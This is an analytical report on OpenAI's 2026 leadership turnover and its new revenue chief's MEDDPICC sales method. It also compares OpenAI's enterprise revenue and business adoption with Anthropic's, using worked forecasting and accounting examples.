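| April | Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer |
| April | Srinivas Narayanan | Technology chief for business applications |
| April | Bill Peebles | A leader of the video model Sora |
| July | Fidji Simo | Head of applications; stayed on as an adviser |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of AI safety teams |
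| By 11 August | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems |
| By 11 August | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist |
| 10 August | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics |
| 11 August | Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer |
| 13 August | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer |
| About 20 August | Kaylin Voss | Vice president for sales in the Americas |
| 25 August | Chris Malone | Head of data centres |

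Four of the people who left (Agarwal, Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar) worked on safety or ethics, so we can learn little from their exits about how OpenAI runs its sales.

The published counts differ because they cover different periods and ranks. The Next Web named only eight of the ten people it counted, including Dresser. Adding Narayanan and Achiam brings the total to ten, so they are probably the other two. Agarwal would make it eleven, but The Next Web may not have considered her senior enough.

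Forlini instead called the change the "fifth C-suite shakeup in the past year", a count limited to executives with "chief" in their titles but covering twelve months. She didn't list the five, and a "shakeup" might also include a change of job inside the company, such as Lightcap's move in April. 24matins' French article *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) counted more than a dozen executives who had left since January. It appeared on 28 August, after the news about Voss and Malone.

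These counts are compatible, but they don't give a rate of turnover because the sources don't include the number of senior managers at OpenAI. Thirteen departures would be alarming among 30 senior managers and much less so among 200.

### Whether the departures have a common cause

Some departures clearly had personal causes. Simo left because a chronic illness had become much worse, and Rouch wanted to focus on recovering from cancer. Lightcap said he was leaving OpenAI after eight years to "start something new" (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*).

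Other departures followed changes that OpenAI had made to people's jobs. Lightcap, Weil and Achiam all moved into new or loosely defined roles before they left, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (2026). Malone had reported directly to Brockman until a reorganisation put him under a vice president. People in that position can often see that they have lost influence. These cases look more like OpenAI easing managers out than failing to keep them.

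By contrast, OpenAI gave Dresser more work in April rather than a vaguer title, and kept putting her in front of customers and reporters. It may have had little choice about the extra work, since Lightcap had been moved and Simo was ill. But if OpenAI had already lost confidence in Dresser, it would probably have found someone else to cover for them.

The short tenures are better evidence of instability than the number of departures. Dresser lasted about eight months, Voss about five, and Malone, who joined in March, about the same. Bakalar stayed less than a year. With tenures this short, OpenAI can't explain the exits as the natural end of long careers. Either it hired people who didn't suit the jobs, or it changed the jobs soon after they arrived.

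The second explanation has some support. OpenAI had reorganised nearly six times in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of the Financial Times report, or nearly five, according to Wallstreetcn's. Several people told the newspaper that the constant changes frustrated some employees. One said that executives were competing for Altman's attention and that Simo was still wielding influence behind the scenes after becoming an adviser. OpenAI replied that Simo was carrying out her advisory role as planned, and that the company worked at an unusual pace and wasn't afraid to change its structure.

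According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes another part of that report, about whether it disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. This doesn't discredit the newspaper's account of the reorganisations, and OpenAI more or less accepts in its reply that there had been many.

Brockman rejected the idea that the departures were unusual. He told CNBC on 17 August that OpenAI was "so much in the spotlight" that every exit received extra attention, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He is right that few private companies have journalists keeping a list of everyone who leaves, but attention doesn't explain why so many recent hires left within a year. Wallstreetcn reported that he also said different stages called for different leadership teams, while he and Altman remained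 constant. That is reassuring about the top two posts, but it implies that he expects the posts below them to keep changing.

Investors had mixed reactions. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the departures worried them, and cited a "pressure cooker" culture. McCormick called the exits a huge red flag so close to an IPO. But 乐天 reported that the backers surprised by Dresser's departure also regarded the turmoil as part of OpenAI's fast-paced culture. They may have got used to it after the board briefly removed Altman in 2023.

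### Turnover in the sales organisation

Voss resigned about a week after OpenAI announced Dresser's exit, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*, which cited one person familiar with the matter. She had been chief revenue officer of Slack, the company Dresser used to run, so she likely left because Dresser did. If so, replacing Dresser also led OpenAI to lose the person running sales in the Americas, and Voss's resignation shouldn't count as separate evidence that OpenAI is unstable.

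Current and former sales employees told Forlini that constant change over the past few years had been exhausting, so the problem began before Dresser arrived. Forlini did not report how many people she spoke to. A few tired employees among roughly 1,200 would be unremarkable, but their account fits the public record of who was in charge.

OpenAI acknowledged the high number of leadership changes and said it was confident in its remaining senior leaders. It told Forlini that other fast-growing companies have similar turnover. That comparison is plausible, because a company that doubles in size may need managers with different experience. But OpenAI gave no figures for other companies, so there is no way to check whether its turnover is typical.

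A salesperson who joined the Americas team in March, around the time Voss did, would have lost the head of the team and the chief revenue officer by the end of August. Responsibility for the whole revenue organisation would also have passed to Brockman. Each new leader may want different reports or a different way of dividing up customers, and salespeople have less time to sell while they adjust. Rajic will have to ask the same people to adjust again.

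## Whether Rajic's sales method suits AI services

OpenAI's salespeople will probably have to adjust to MEDDPICC, an eight-point checklist for judging whether a large sale is likely to close. Forlini called Rajic a disciple of it, and former colleagues told her that he treats selling as more of a science than an art. Rajic declined to comment for her profile but confirmed its details. It is hard to say whether the method suits OpenAI, because salespeople devised it for expensive software with a price agreed in advance, while much of OpenAI's business revenue depends on what customers do after they sign.

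### Where the checklist came from

PTC, a software company near Boston, sold design tools to manufacturers. When its sales force reached about 300 people, it could no longer hire fast enough to replace those who left, according to MEDDICC's *Who Created MEDDIC?* (2026). PTC asked Dick Dunkel and Jack Napoli, who worked under its head of sales, John McMahon, to solve the problem. MEDDICC sells training in the MEDDIC sales method, so it has reason to present the method's history favorably.

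Dunkel gave a fuller account in an interview with MEDDICC. His version is the more modest one, even though he joined the company in 2023, according to MEDDICC's *Game-Changing Move* (2023). He was preparing a course for PTC salespeople with a few months' experience, and one exercise was to discuss why PTC won deals, lost them or saw them delayed. The same six answers kept coming up: metrics, economic buyer, decision criteria, decision process, pain and champion. Dunkel turned them into the acronym MEDDIC, with the I standing for "identify pain", and McMahon told him, "Let's run with it." One trainee called it the worst acronym he had ever heard, but rang a couple of weeks later to say he used it every day.

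Dunkel claims credit only for the "packaging". Experienced salespeople supplied the ideas, and a sales book popular at PTC already covered the economic buyer and the champion. Accounts of the origin differ. Salesforce, for example, credits Napoli alone.

Only six of the eight letters existed in 1996, although Forlini dates them all to that year. Sales teams later added a second C, for competition, and a P, for paper process (MEDDICC, 2026). Some teams still treat the paper process as part of the decision process.

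McMahon later ran sales at BMC Software, where Rajic worked with him, and one of Forlini's sources called Rajic his protégé. McMahon also advised AppDynamics, according to the Masters of MEDDICC podcast page *John McMahon*, so he may have continued to influence Rajic there. Shardul Shah, an investor who has known Rajic for years, told Forlini that sales executives from this tradition are the "PTC Mafia" of their field.

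### One deal, eight questions

Suppose a bank is thinking of buying coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, for its 2,000 developers. The seller expects each developer to use $250 worth a month:

2,000 × $250 × 12 = $6 million a year

In this invented deal, the seller has filled in the checklist as follows.

| Point | What the seller must find out | At the bank |
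|---|---|---|
| Metrics | What measurable gain will the customer get? | In a trial, each developer saved two hours a week |
| Economic buyer | Who can release the money, and does that person agree? | Probably the chief information officer, whom the seller has not met |
| Decision criteria | On what grounds will the customer choose? | Quality of the code, security and cost |
| Decision process | Who decides, in what order and by when? | Engineers recommend a product in March and a committee decides in April |
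| Paper process | Which legal, security and purchasing steps come before a signature? | About ten weeks of security and contract reviews |
| Identify pain | What problem makes the customer act now? | The bank is a year late in replacing its payments software |
| Champion | Who has influence inside the customer and will argue for the purchase? | The head of payments engineering, who ran the trial |
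| Competition | What else could the customer do? | Buy from Anthropic, build its own tool or wait a year |

The savings look good on paper. If an hour of a developer's time costs the bank $75, and developers work 46 weeks a year, the agents would save more than twice what they cost:

2,000 × 2 hours × 46 weeks × $75 = $13.8 million a year

A sales manager would still doubt this deal, because the seller has not met the economic buyer. The head of payments engineering can recommend the agents but can't spend $6 million on them. The chief information officer may also question the $13.8 million, since saving developers' time does not save the bank cash unless it hires fewer people or finishes profitable work sooner. The manager would tell the seller to meet the economic buyer, and would not count the deal as likely until then.

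A gap in the paper process would instead raise doubt about when the deal would close. The bank might want the agents and have the money, but a seller who did not know about the ten weeks of reviews could promise a signature in April and get it in July. The deal would slip into the next quarter, which matters a great deal to a company that has given investors a sales forecast.

The seller also needs to check that a friendly contact is really a champion. Andy Whyte, MEDDICC's founder, calls the contact a "coach" until the seller has confirmed this. A good test would be to ask the head of payments engineering to arrange the meeting with the chief information officer. Someone who likes the product but keeps putting off the introduction is probably only a coach.

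Companies can require these answers at set stages of a sale. For instance, a seller might have to meet the economic buyer before moving a deal to the proposal stage. Two deals at the same stage then have roughly the same things settled, whoever is selling, so the company can add them up.

### From the checklist to a forecast

A simple sales forecast multiplies the value of each deal by its chance of closing. Suppose the seller overlooks the missing meeting and gives the bank deal a 70% chance, and the sales team has three other open deals.

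| Customer | Value | Chance of closing | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $6 million | 70% | $4.2 million |
| Insurer | $3 million | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Retailer | $2 million | 80% | $1.6 million |
| Manufacturer | $4 million | 25% | $1.0 million |
| Total | $15 million | | $8.3 million |

If the manager spots the unanswered question and cuts the bank's chance to 20%, the bank contributes $1.2 million and the forecast falls 36%, to $5.3 million.

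The checklist doesn't supply the percentages. A company normally calculates them from how often similar deals have closed, but OpenAI has been selling agents to large companies for only a short time, so its early percentages will be partly guesswork.

The team also won't sell exactly $8.3 million, since the bank will either sign or not. Over hundreds of deals, good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but errors from shared optimism don't. If salespeople rate every deal ten percentage points too high, this forecast is $1.5 million too high, and the error grows with the pipeline. MEDDPICC is useful mainly against this kind of error, because it gives a manager facts to check, such as whether the seller has met the chief information officer, when there is no way to check how confident the seller ought to feel.

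PTC itself did not always achieve the predictability that Rajic's admirers promise. Dunkel recalled that its salespeople sometimes made forecasts that the pipeline did not support and then had to find a way to meet them. He admitted this was not necessarily healthy and recommended putting more effort into finding new prospects to avoid scrambling at the end of every quarter. Even when a checklist shows that a forecast is too high, executives have to be willing to lower it.

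### Judging new salespeople early

A deal like the bank's might take nine months, so a manager who judges new salespeople by signed contracts learns very little in their first six months. Managers in Rajic's tradition instead count the first meetings a new seller sets up and the product demonstrations they give, Forlini reported, and use these figures to predict within a few months who will succeed. Peets, whose firm is helping OpenAI build its sales team, also looks at how deals progress from stage to stage and what share of them convert, according to a summary of his interviews by Antoine Buteau.

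Suppose experienced salespeople win one contract for every 15 first meetings. A new seller who holds 30 meetings in three months can expect about two contracts, and one who holds 10 can expect less than one. Their manager can see this difference from the number of meetings, long before either has sold anything.

Managers do not hesitate to dismiss sellers who fall short, a former colleague of Rajic's told Forlini. The colleague said the aim is a "highly predictable, scalable go-to-market machine". If a company knows how many of its new sellers will succeed and roughly how much each will sell, it can estimate next year's revenue from this year's hiring. Dismissing weak sellers quickly also limits the damage they can do, since a bank that has had a bad first meeting may not agree to another.

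But salespeople can inflate the numbers their managers track. A seller who needs five more first meetings by Friday can hold them with people who have no budget and no intention of buying. At OpenAI, the count may be unreliable even without deliberate inflation. Dresser wrote in April that the sales team used an AI agent to research companies that had made contact, score them, email the promising ones and update the customer records. A new seller with many first meetings may just have received more leads from the agent. Conversion rates are harder to inflate but take longer to measure.

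Early dismissal also means losing some good people. Suppose OpenAI hires 100 salespeople, 60 of whom would do well if they stayed. After three months, the indicators flag 30 of the 40 weak ones but also 12 of the good ones. OpenAI would dismiss 42 people, more than a quarter of whom would have succeeded. These figures are invented, but any early test wrongly flags some good people, and an earlier test usually flags more.

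Salespeople with the largest customers may be most at risk. A seller who spends three months winning over one bank could meet 20 of its staff and still record only one first meeting. According to Buteau, Peets warns that hiring quickly can also shrink each salesperson's territory. A new seller could then record few first meetings because too few companies are left to call, which is the employer's fault.

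PTC had set Dunkel and Napoli to work on the problem of losing salespeople, and OpenAI's sales staff were already tired of constant change when Rajic arrived. He seems to rely on more than dismissals. In *Thinking Like an Executive with Dali Rajic* (2023), an episode of the Revenue Builders podcast, which McMahon co-hosts, he discussed training at length and described celebrating "every small win". A low meeting count can be a reason to coach someone as well as to dismiss them. It is unclear how patient Rajic will be at OpenAI.

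An unnamed person told In Practise, which publishes interviews about companies, that Zscaler's sales quotas added up to far more than the sales it forecast to investors. If the quotas totaled $130 million and the forecast was $100 million, for example, Zscaler could meet its forecast with salespeople reaching only 77% of their targets on average. Investors would see reliable results, while many salespeople would feel that they had failed. The interview is undated and the published extract does not name Rajic, so it is not evidence of how he set quotas.

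### Why large AI contracts fit the method

The strongest reason to use MEDDPICC at OpenAI is that large companies still buy AI much as they buy other important software. Someone controls the budget, lawyers review the contract and a security team decides whether the product is safe.

Agents probably make these reviews longer, because an agent with access to a bank's systems could change a customer's records, while a chatbot that gives a bad answer wastes an employee's time. Dresser wrote that companies wanted agents connected to their internal systems and governed by "the right permissions and controls". Someone at the customer has to decide what those permissions are, and a seller who identifies that person early in the sale will have a better idea of when the deal can close.

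Other companies are often involved too. OpenAI sells Frontier, which large organisations use to build and manage agents, and works with consulting firms such as McKinsey and Accenture to connect its technology to customers' systems. A customer may therefore have to agree terms with a consultant as well as with OpenAI. Some sales teams add another P, for partners, to the checklist to cover such cases, according to MEDDICC.

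Dunkel also argues that a startup can hire a few brilliant salespeople and let them work as they like, but a larger company can't find enough of them and needs a process that ordinary good salespeople can follow. OpenAI's commercial organisation, with about 1,200 people, is much too large to rely on brilliant salespeople alone. Dunkel said that in a large sales force MEDDIC can become "more of an operating system", which sounds much like the "revenue operating system" that OpenAI asked Rajic to build. The similar wording may be a coincidence, since technology executives use the term "operating system" for many things.

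Salespeople trained in this tradition also have experience with usage-based pricing. Forlini's examples of executives who came out of the tradition include people from MongoDB, which makes database software, and Datadog, which sells monitoring tools. McMahon advised MongoDB and Snowflake. All three companies charge largely by use.

The comparison is encouraging for Rajic, but those products are harder to leave than AI models. A company that keeps its records in a MongoDB database has to move them before it can switch, and may also have to rewrite software. A developer who is unhappy with one AI model can often send the same request to another company's model with small changes. OpenAI therefore has less reason to assume that this year's customers will stay next year.

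### What the signature leaves open

The bank's $6 million was an estimate. If the bank pays by usage and only 800 of its 2,000 developers adopt the agents, OpenAI will receive $2.4 million. If all 2,000 use them twice as much as expected, it will receive $12 million. The seller could have answered all eight questions correctly in either case, because none of them is about whether developers will change their habits once they have the agents.

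OpenAI could narrow the range by asking the bank to commit to a minimum, say $3 million a year. That would protect OpenAI if few developers used the agents, but only until the contract came up for renewal. A bank that had paid for $3 million of use but needed only $2.4 million would probably ask for a smaller commitment next time.

A better forecast would include expected use as well as the chance of signing. If the bank has a 70% chance of signing, and similar customers have used 60% of what the seller expected, the calculation becomes:

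$6 million × 70% × 60% = $2.52 million

That is $1.68 million less than the original forecast for the same deal. To find the second percentage, OpenAI has to study how earlier customers used its products, which it can't learn from meeting counts.

Whyte, who sells training in MEDDPICC, has noticed a similar weakness. He wrote that trust is central to every deal because companies can quickly stop paying for software they rent, and he half-seriously suggested adding a T for trust to the acronym. So even he thinks the method may need to take more account of what happens after the sale. Peets and McMahon also discussed how to judge the quality of revenue in Force Management's *Why Fast Growth is a Pipeline to Expose Weak Sales Organizations*, so Rajic's circle evidently knows that a signed contract may not bring lasting income.

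### When customers start before the sale

Another difference is that employees may already have used an AI service before their company buys it. In the 1990s, PTC salespeople had to introduce manufacturers to design software that many of them had never tried. Dresser wrote that ChatGPT was easier for companies to introduce because it had 900 million weekly users, so employees "already know how to work with it".

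At the invented bank, 300 developers might be using OpenAI's coding tool before any salesperson calls. They would already know what problem it solves, and the keenest might make a good champion. The number of weekly users would then be a better early sign of a large contract than the number of first meetings. Rajic's approach could still be useful if he chose different leading indicators, but a manager who kept counting meetings would give the seller too much credit for demand that the product had created.

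At a Fortune conference in September 2025, Ashley Kramer, who held the title of chief revenue officer before Dresser, contrasted OpenAI with competitors that gave chatbots away or made big marketing efforts. Goldman quoted her as saying, "For us, it's all about the usage and the value." She said OpenAI would put research first, build products from it and measure whether customers benefited from them.

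Events since then mostly support her. OpenAI's revenue jumped in July, just after it released a better model. In mid-September, Forlini reported that businesses were spending more on OpenAI's new Astra model than on Anthropic's Fable, according to data from Ramp, which tracks company spending. Rajic had been at OpenAI for less than a month, too short a time for a new sales method to have caused the change.

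Still, Kramer was arguing against marketing, not against organised selling. She also said some of the work was repeatable, because OpenAI could use what it learned from helping one bank to help the next. This is close to what Brockman wants from Rajic. The difference is mainly one of emphasis. Kramer expected good research to win customers, while salespeople in Rajic's tradition assume that a good product can still lose if nobody finds the person with the budget, and both are probably right about large banks.

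OpenAI may now be putting more emphasis on sales. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report in December that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of user growth. It is unclear whether Rajic influenced this. If Dresser was right that familiarity with ChatGPT makes business sales easier, this shift could raise revenue now but make later sales harder.

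### How falling prices affect the forecast

Prices of AI services tend to fall as models become cheaper to run and competitors undercut one another. Revenue from usage-based pricing is the price multiplied by the amount used, so a seller can keep every customer and still bring in less money. After a 40% price cut, OpenAI would receive 60% of the old price for each unit of work. To keep revenue level, use would have to reach:

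1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times its previous level

That is a rise of about 67%. The required increase is always larger than the cut, and the gap widens as the cut gets deeper. A 20% cut requires a 25% rise in use, and a 50% cut requires use to double.

After a 40% cut, the bank could do the same work for $3.6 million instead of $6 million. It might give the agents jobs that had been too expensive before, such as checking code that nobody had looked at for years, and end up spending more. Or it might have no further work for them and keep the savings. OpenAI could not tell from the original checklist which was more likely, but a customer success team that knew the bank well might be able to, and could also suggest new uses.

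Price cuts also make it harder to judge salespeople. If a seller's customers increase their use by 50% after a 40% price cut, revenue from them falls by 10%. A manager who looked only at revenue would conclude that the seller had done badly. Because Rajic's method depends on dismissing weak sellers quickly, it could lead to the dismissal of good ones. He would need to track use and revenue separately.

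With an ordinary fixed-price licence, a price cut usually does not affect an existing customer until renewal, so the seller has time to prepare and the company knows when it will lose revenue. OpenAI gets no such warning with pay-as-you-go customers, because a price cut lowers their bills immediately.

### Whether such methods raise sales

Supporters offer weak evidence for MEDDPICC, and most of it comes from people who sell the method or made their careers with it. MEDDICC's training page quotes a customer who noticed faster deals and better win rates, but companies choose which testimonials to print, so this is little evidence of the typical result.

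Win rates can also improve without any increase in sales. A salesperson who pursues 20 deals and wins five has a win rate of 25%. If using the checklist leads that person to drop ten hopeless deals, and the same five customers still buy, the rate doubles to 50% but revenue doesn't change. Sales would rise only if the salesperson used the time saved to win other customers. Dunkel thinks a salesperson with plenty of prospects becomes more selective, which is plausible, but he gave no figures.

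PTC's own growth is the most famous example. MEDDICC writes that much of the company's rise to $1 billion is credited to the discipline the method brought. But Dunkel said sales grew from $300 million to $1 billion while he was there, and he devised the acronym only after working as a salesman for a time, so PTC had reached at least $300 million without it. The company also had a product that Dunkel called revolutionary, so it would probably have kept growing anyway.

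Whyte sees a link between how fast companies grow and how strictly they apply MEDDPICC. Even if the link is real, growth could be the cause, since a fast-growing company has more new salespeople to train and more money to train them with. Companies that used the method and failed are also less likely to appear on podcasts about it.

The method has some support from buyers. An eWeek writer who had asked chief information officers what was wrong with technology sales found McMahon's ideas surprisingly close to what they wanted. However, he read McMahon's book on the advice of his employer's sales trainers, and customers can like a sales method without buying more.

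A convincing test would be to train randomly chosen sales teams in the method and compare their revenue with that of untrained teams over a year or two. MEDDICC cites no such comparison in its history of the method. Until there is one, it is safer to expect MEDDPICC to improve forecasts than to increase sales. Better forecasts would be useful to a company preparing an IPO even if sales didn't increase.

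### What Rajic has done at OpenAI so far

Most of what is known about Rajic's methods comes from his earlier jobs. OpenAI did not mention MEDDPICC when it announced his appointment. MediaPost's *OpenAI's New Revenue Officer Comes From Alphabet's Wiz* (2026) interpreted the appointment as a move towards "performance and metrics frameworks". That is a reasonable guess, but the article appeared the day after the announcement, before Rajic had started work.

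His recruits are better evidence, because he chose them. McCarthy worked at AppDynamics and ThoughtSpot, and the two sales executives Rajic recruited from Snowflake also come from a company that McMahon advised. They have probably all used MEDDPICC or something like it, so Rajic would not need to teach it. But hiring them does not show how strictly he applies the method, or whether he has changed it for customers who pay by use.

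How OpenAI pays its salespeople would be more revealing. If they earn commission on a contract's value at signing, they have a reason to sign the bank for $6 million and move on. They would have more reason to come back and help the other 1,200 developers get started if part of their pay depended on how much the customer later uses.

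## How far OpenAI trailed Anthropic among business customers

Axios reported that Brockman hopes the new team will take OpenAI past Anthropic in business adoption. When OpenAI appointed Rajic in August, it was well behind Anthropic in revenue and a few percentage points behind in the share of American businesses that paid it. By the end of October it had not clearly closed either gap. The size of the revenue gap depends heavily on how the two companies count sales made through cloud providers.

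### Revenue by quarter

OpenAI was still ahead at the start of 2026 and fell behind for the first time in the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's revenue as a share of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.73 billion | 120% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion | 58% |
| Third | $10 billion | $16.96 billion | 59% |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic published them in its IPO filing, where it is legally liable for serious errors. OpenAI's figures come from what it told investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's first two quarters from the original filing of 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) added the third a week later. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026)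 collects the press reports of OpenAI's second and third quarters, and the research firm Sacra gives the first.

Two days after OpenAI announced Rajic's appointment, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than 70% above OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 144% in three months, compared with 18% for OpenAI's.

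Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, so OpenAI stopped losing ground in proportion and stayed at just under 60% of Anthropic's revenue. The gap in dollars widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion. Rajic can take little credit or blame for these results, since he was at OpenAI for only the last five weeks of the quarter.

But Anthropic's growth was slowing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that the company added $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, the first time it had added less than in the previous quarter. OpenAI added $3.3 billion, up from $1 billion in the spring.

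Price cuts account for part of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company estimated cheaper models and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without those price cuts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used the models just as much at the old prices. OpenAI also cut its prices but has not said how much revenue it gave up.

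### Revenue from businesses alone

These totals include consumer revenue, which matters much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Neither company has published its enterprise revenue for the quarter, so the gap Brockman cares about can only be estimated.

Anthropic divides its revenue by how customers pay. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the IPO filing, puts usage charges at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%. The usage share does not measure enterprise revenue, because an individual programmer can pay by use and a law firm can buy subscriptions for its staff.

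Anthropic's figures for large customers are more helpful. Just over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. Customers that large must nearly all be organisations, so business revenue probably makes up at least three quarters of Anthropic's total. For OpenAI the share is a little over half. Applied to the third quarter, these shares give:

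OpenAI: $10 billion × 50% = $5 billion

Anthropic: $16.96 billion × 74% ≈ $12.5 billion

On this estimate, Anthropic earned about 2.5 times as much as OpenAI from businesses, compared with 1.7 times as much overall. Both business revenue figures are probably too low, because OpenAI's business share was above 50% and Anthropic also sells to many small companies that spend less than $100,000. The 74% also covers a full year, not the quarter. Still, only large errors would change the conclusion that OpenAI trails by more among businesses than in total revenue.

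### One $100 sale, counted two ways

Part of the difference comes from accounting. Businesses often buy AI through the cloud provider they already use, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because they have a contract with it and their security staff have approved it. Suppose a retailer pays a cloud provider $100 for AI services. The provider keeps $20 and passes $80 to the AI company, which spends $50 running the models. The AI company can record the sale in either of two ways.

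| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's share, recorded as a cost | $20 | None |
| Cost of running the models | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

The AI company keeps the same $30 either way, but it looks larger under gross accounting and more profitable for its size under net accounting.

Anthropic counts its partner sales gross, while OpenAI counts some of its own net. The choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service, and which is the agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Anthropic considers itself the principal and treats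 the cloud providers as distributors, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when customers buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. American accounting rules allow both positions.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Her sources said investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by counting partner sales as Anthropic does. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* relayed a Reuters report, citing a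 person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion.

The $20 billion difference was about as large as the annualized revenue that Friar had reported for the whole company at the end of 2025. Anthropic's latest figure at the time was about $65 billion, so the $70 billion figure, taken at face value, put OpenAI back in front. It also implied growth of 75% within weeks from August's $40 billion, when the like-for-like increase was about 25%.

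The same ratio gives a rough idea of how OpenAI's third quarter would look under Anthropic's method:

$10 billion × (70 ÷ 50) = $14 billion

OpenAI has not reported such a figure, and the share of sales going through partners may have been different over the full quarter. The comparison can also be made by converting Anthropic's revenue to net. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that this would lower its revenue by only about 6% to 10%.

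| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $10 billion | $17 billion | 70% |
| Both gross | About $14 billion | $17 billion | About 21% |
| Both net | $10 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion | 53–59% |

Anthropic leads in every row, but OpenAI could erase a 21% lead in a good year, while a lead of more than 50% is much harder to overcome. The two like-for-like rows differ so much because partners seem to keep far more of the money spent on OpenAI's models. If the $70 billion figure was right, partners kept $20 billion of it, or about 29%, compared with 6% to 10% for Anthropic. Perhaps more of OpenAI's sales go through partners, or Microsoft keeps a larger part of each sale. The $70 billion may also have rested on generous assumptions. OpenAI has not published the calculation, and it has a reason to prefer the larger number because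 it is preparing to sell shares.

Gross revenue is a better measure than net revenue of which company's models businesses are choosing, because it counts everything they spend. But it is a poor measure of Rajic's work. When Microsoft's salespeople sell a customer OpenAI's models on Azure, the whole sale counts towards OpenAI's gross revenue, even if nobody at OpenAI has spoken to the customer. Net revenue at least leaves out the part that Microsoft keeps.

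### Which AI companies businesses pay

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. Its monthly index counts a business as an AI company's customer if it paid that company anything during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Because it is based on payments, the index is a useful check on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own claims.

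| Month of 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 points |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 points |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 points |

The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* and the August figures from its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The latest figures, for October, come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, also gave the change since September, so September's shares can be calculated. OpenAI narrowed the gap in September, Rajic's first full month, then lost that ground in October. Neither change was large enough to mean much.

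Anthropic first took the lead in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The same release shows that Anthropic's share had quadrupled over the previous year, while OpenAI's had barely changed. Ramp's later releases have higher levels for both companies, so the difference between April and June can't be read as two months of growth.

Most of these businesses were evidently not choosing one company over the other. In October, 56.8% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI from any company. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, many must have paid both:

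44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

That is the smallest possible overlap, and it means that at least seven in ten of OpenAI's customers in the sample also paid Anthropic. This is mostly good news for Rajic, because his team only has to persuade these companies to give OpenAI more of their work, not introduce them to it or get it through their purchasing departments. But if he succeeded, a count of paying businesses would not change, because these companies already pay OpenAI.

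### Who is missing from Ramp's data

Ramp's data covers more than 70,000 businesses according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, and more than 85,000 according to Benaich. All of them are American, and technology companies are overrepresented because Ramp's card is popular in Silicon Valley. This probably inflates Anthropic's share, since its main strength is coding tools. The sample also leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers, such as American Express. OpenAI hired Rajic to win those customers, so he could sign several of the world's biggest banks without changing Ramp's figures.

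Ramp's data probably also misses many sales through cloud providers. A company that uses OpenAI's models through Azure pays Microsoft, and Ramp may not be able to tell what the payment was for. If OpenAI relies on partners more than Anthropic does, as the $70 billion figure suggests, Ramp would undercount OpenAI's customers by more than Anthropic's.

### Who gets the money

A company could lead comfortably in Ramp's index, which counts paying businesses, and still earn less than its competitor, because so few businesses spend heavily. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee in October, compared with about $16 for the median firm overall.

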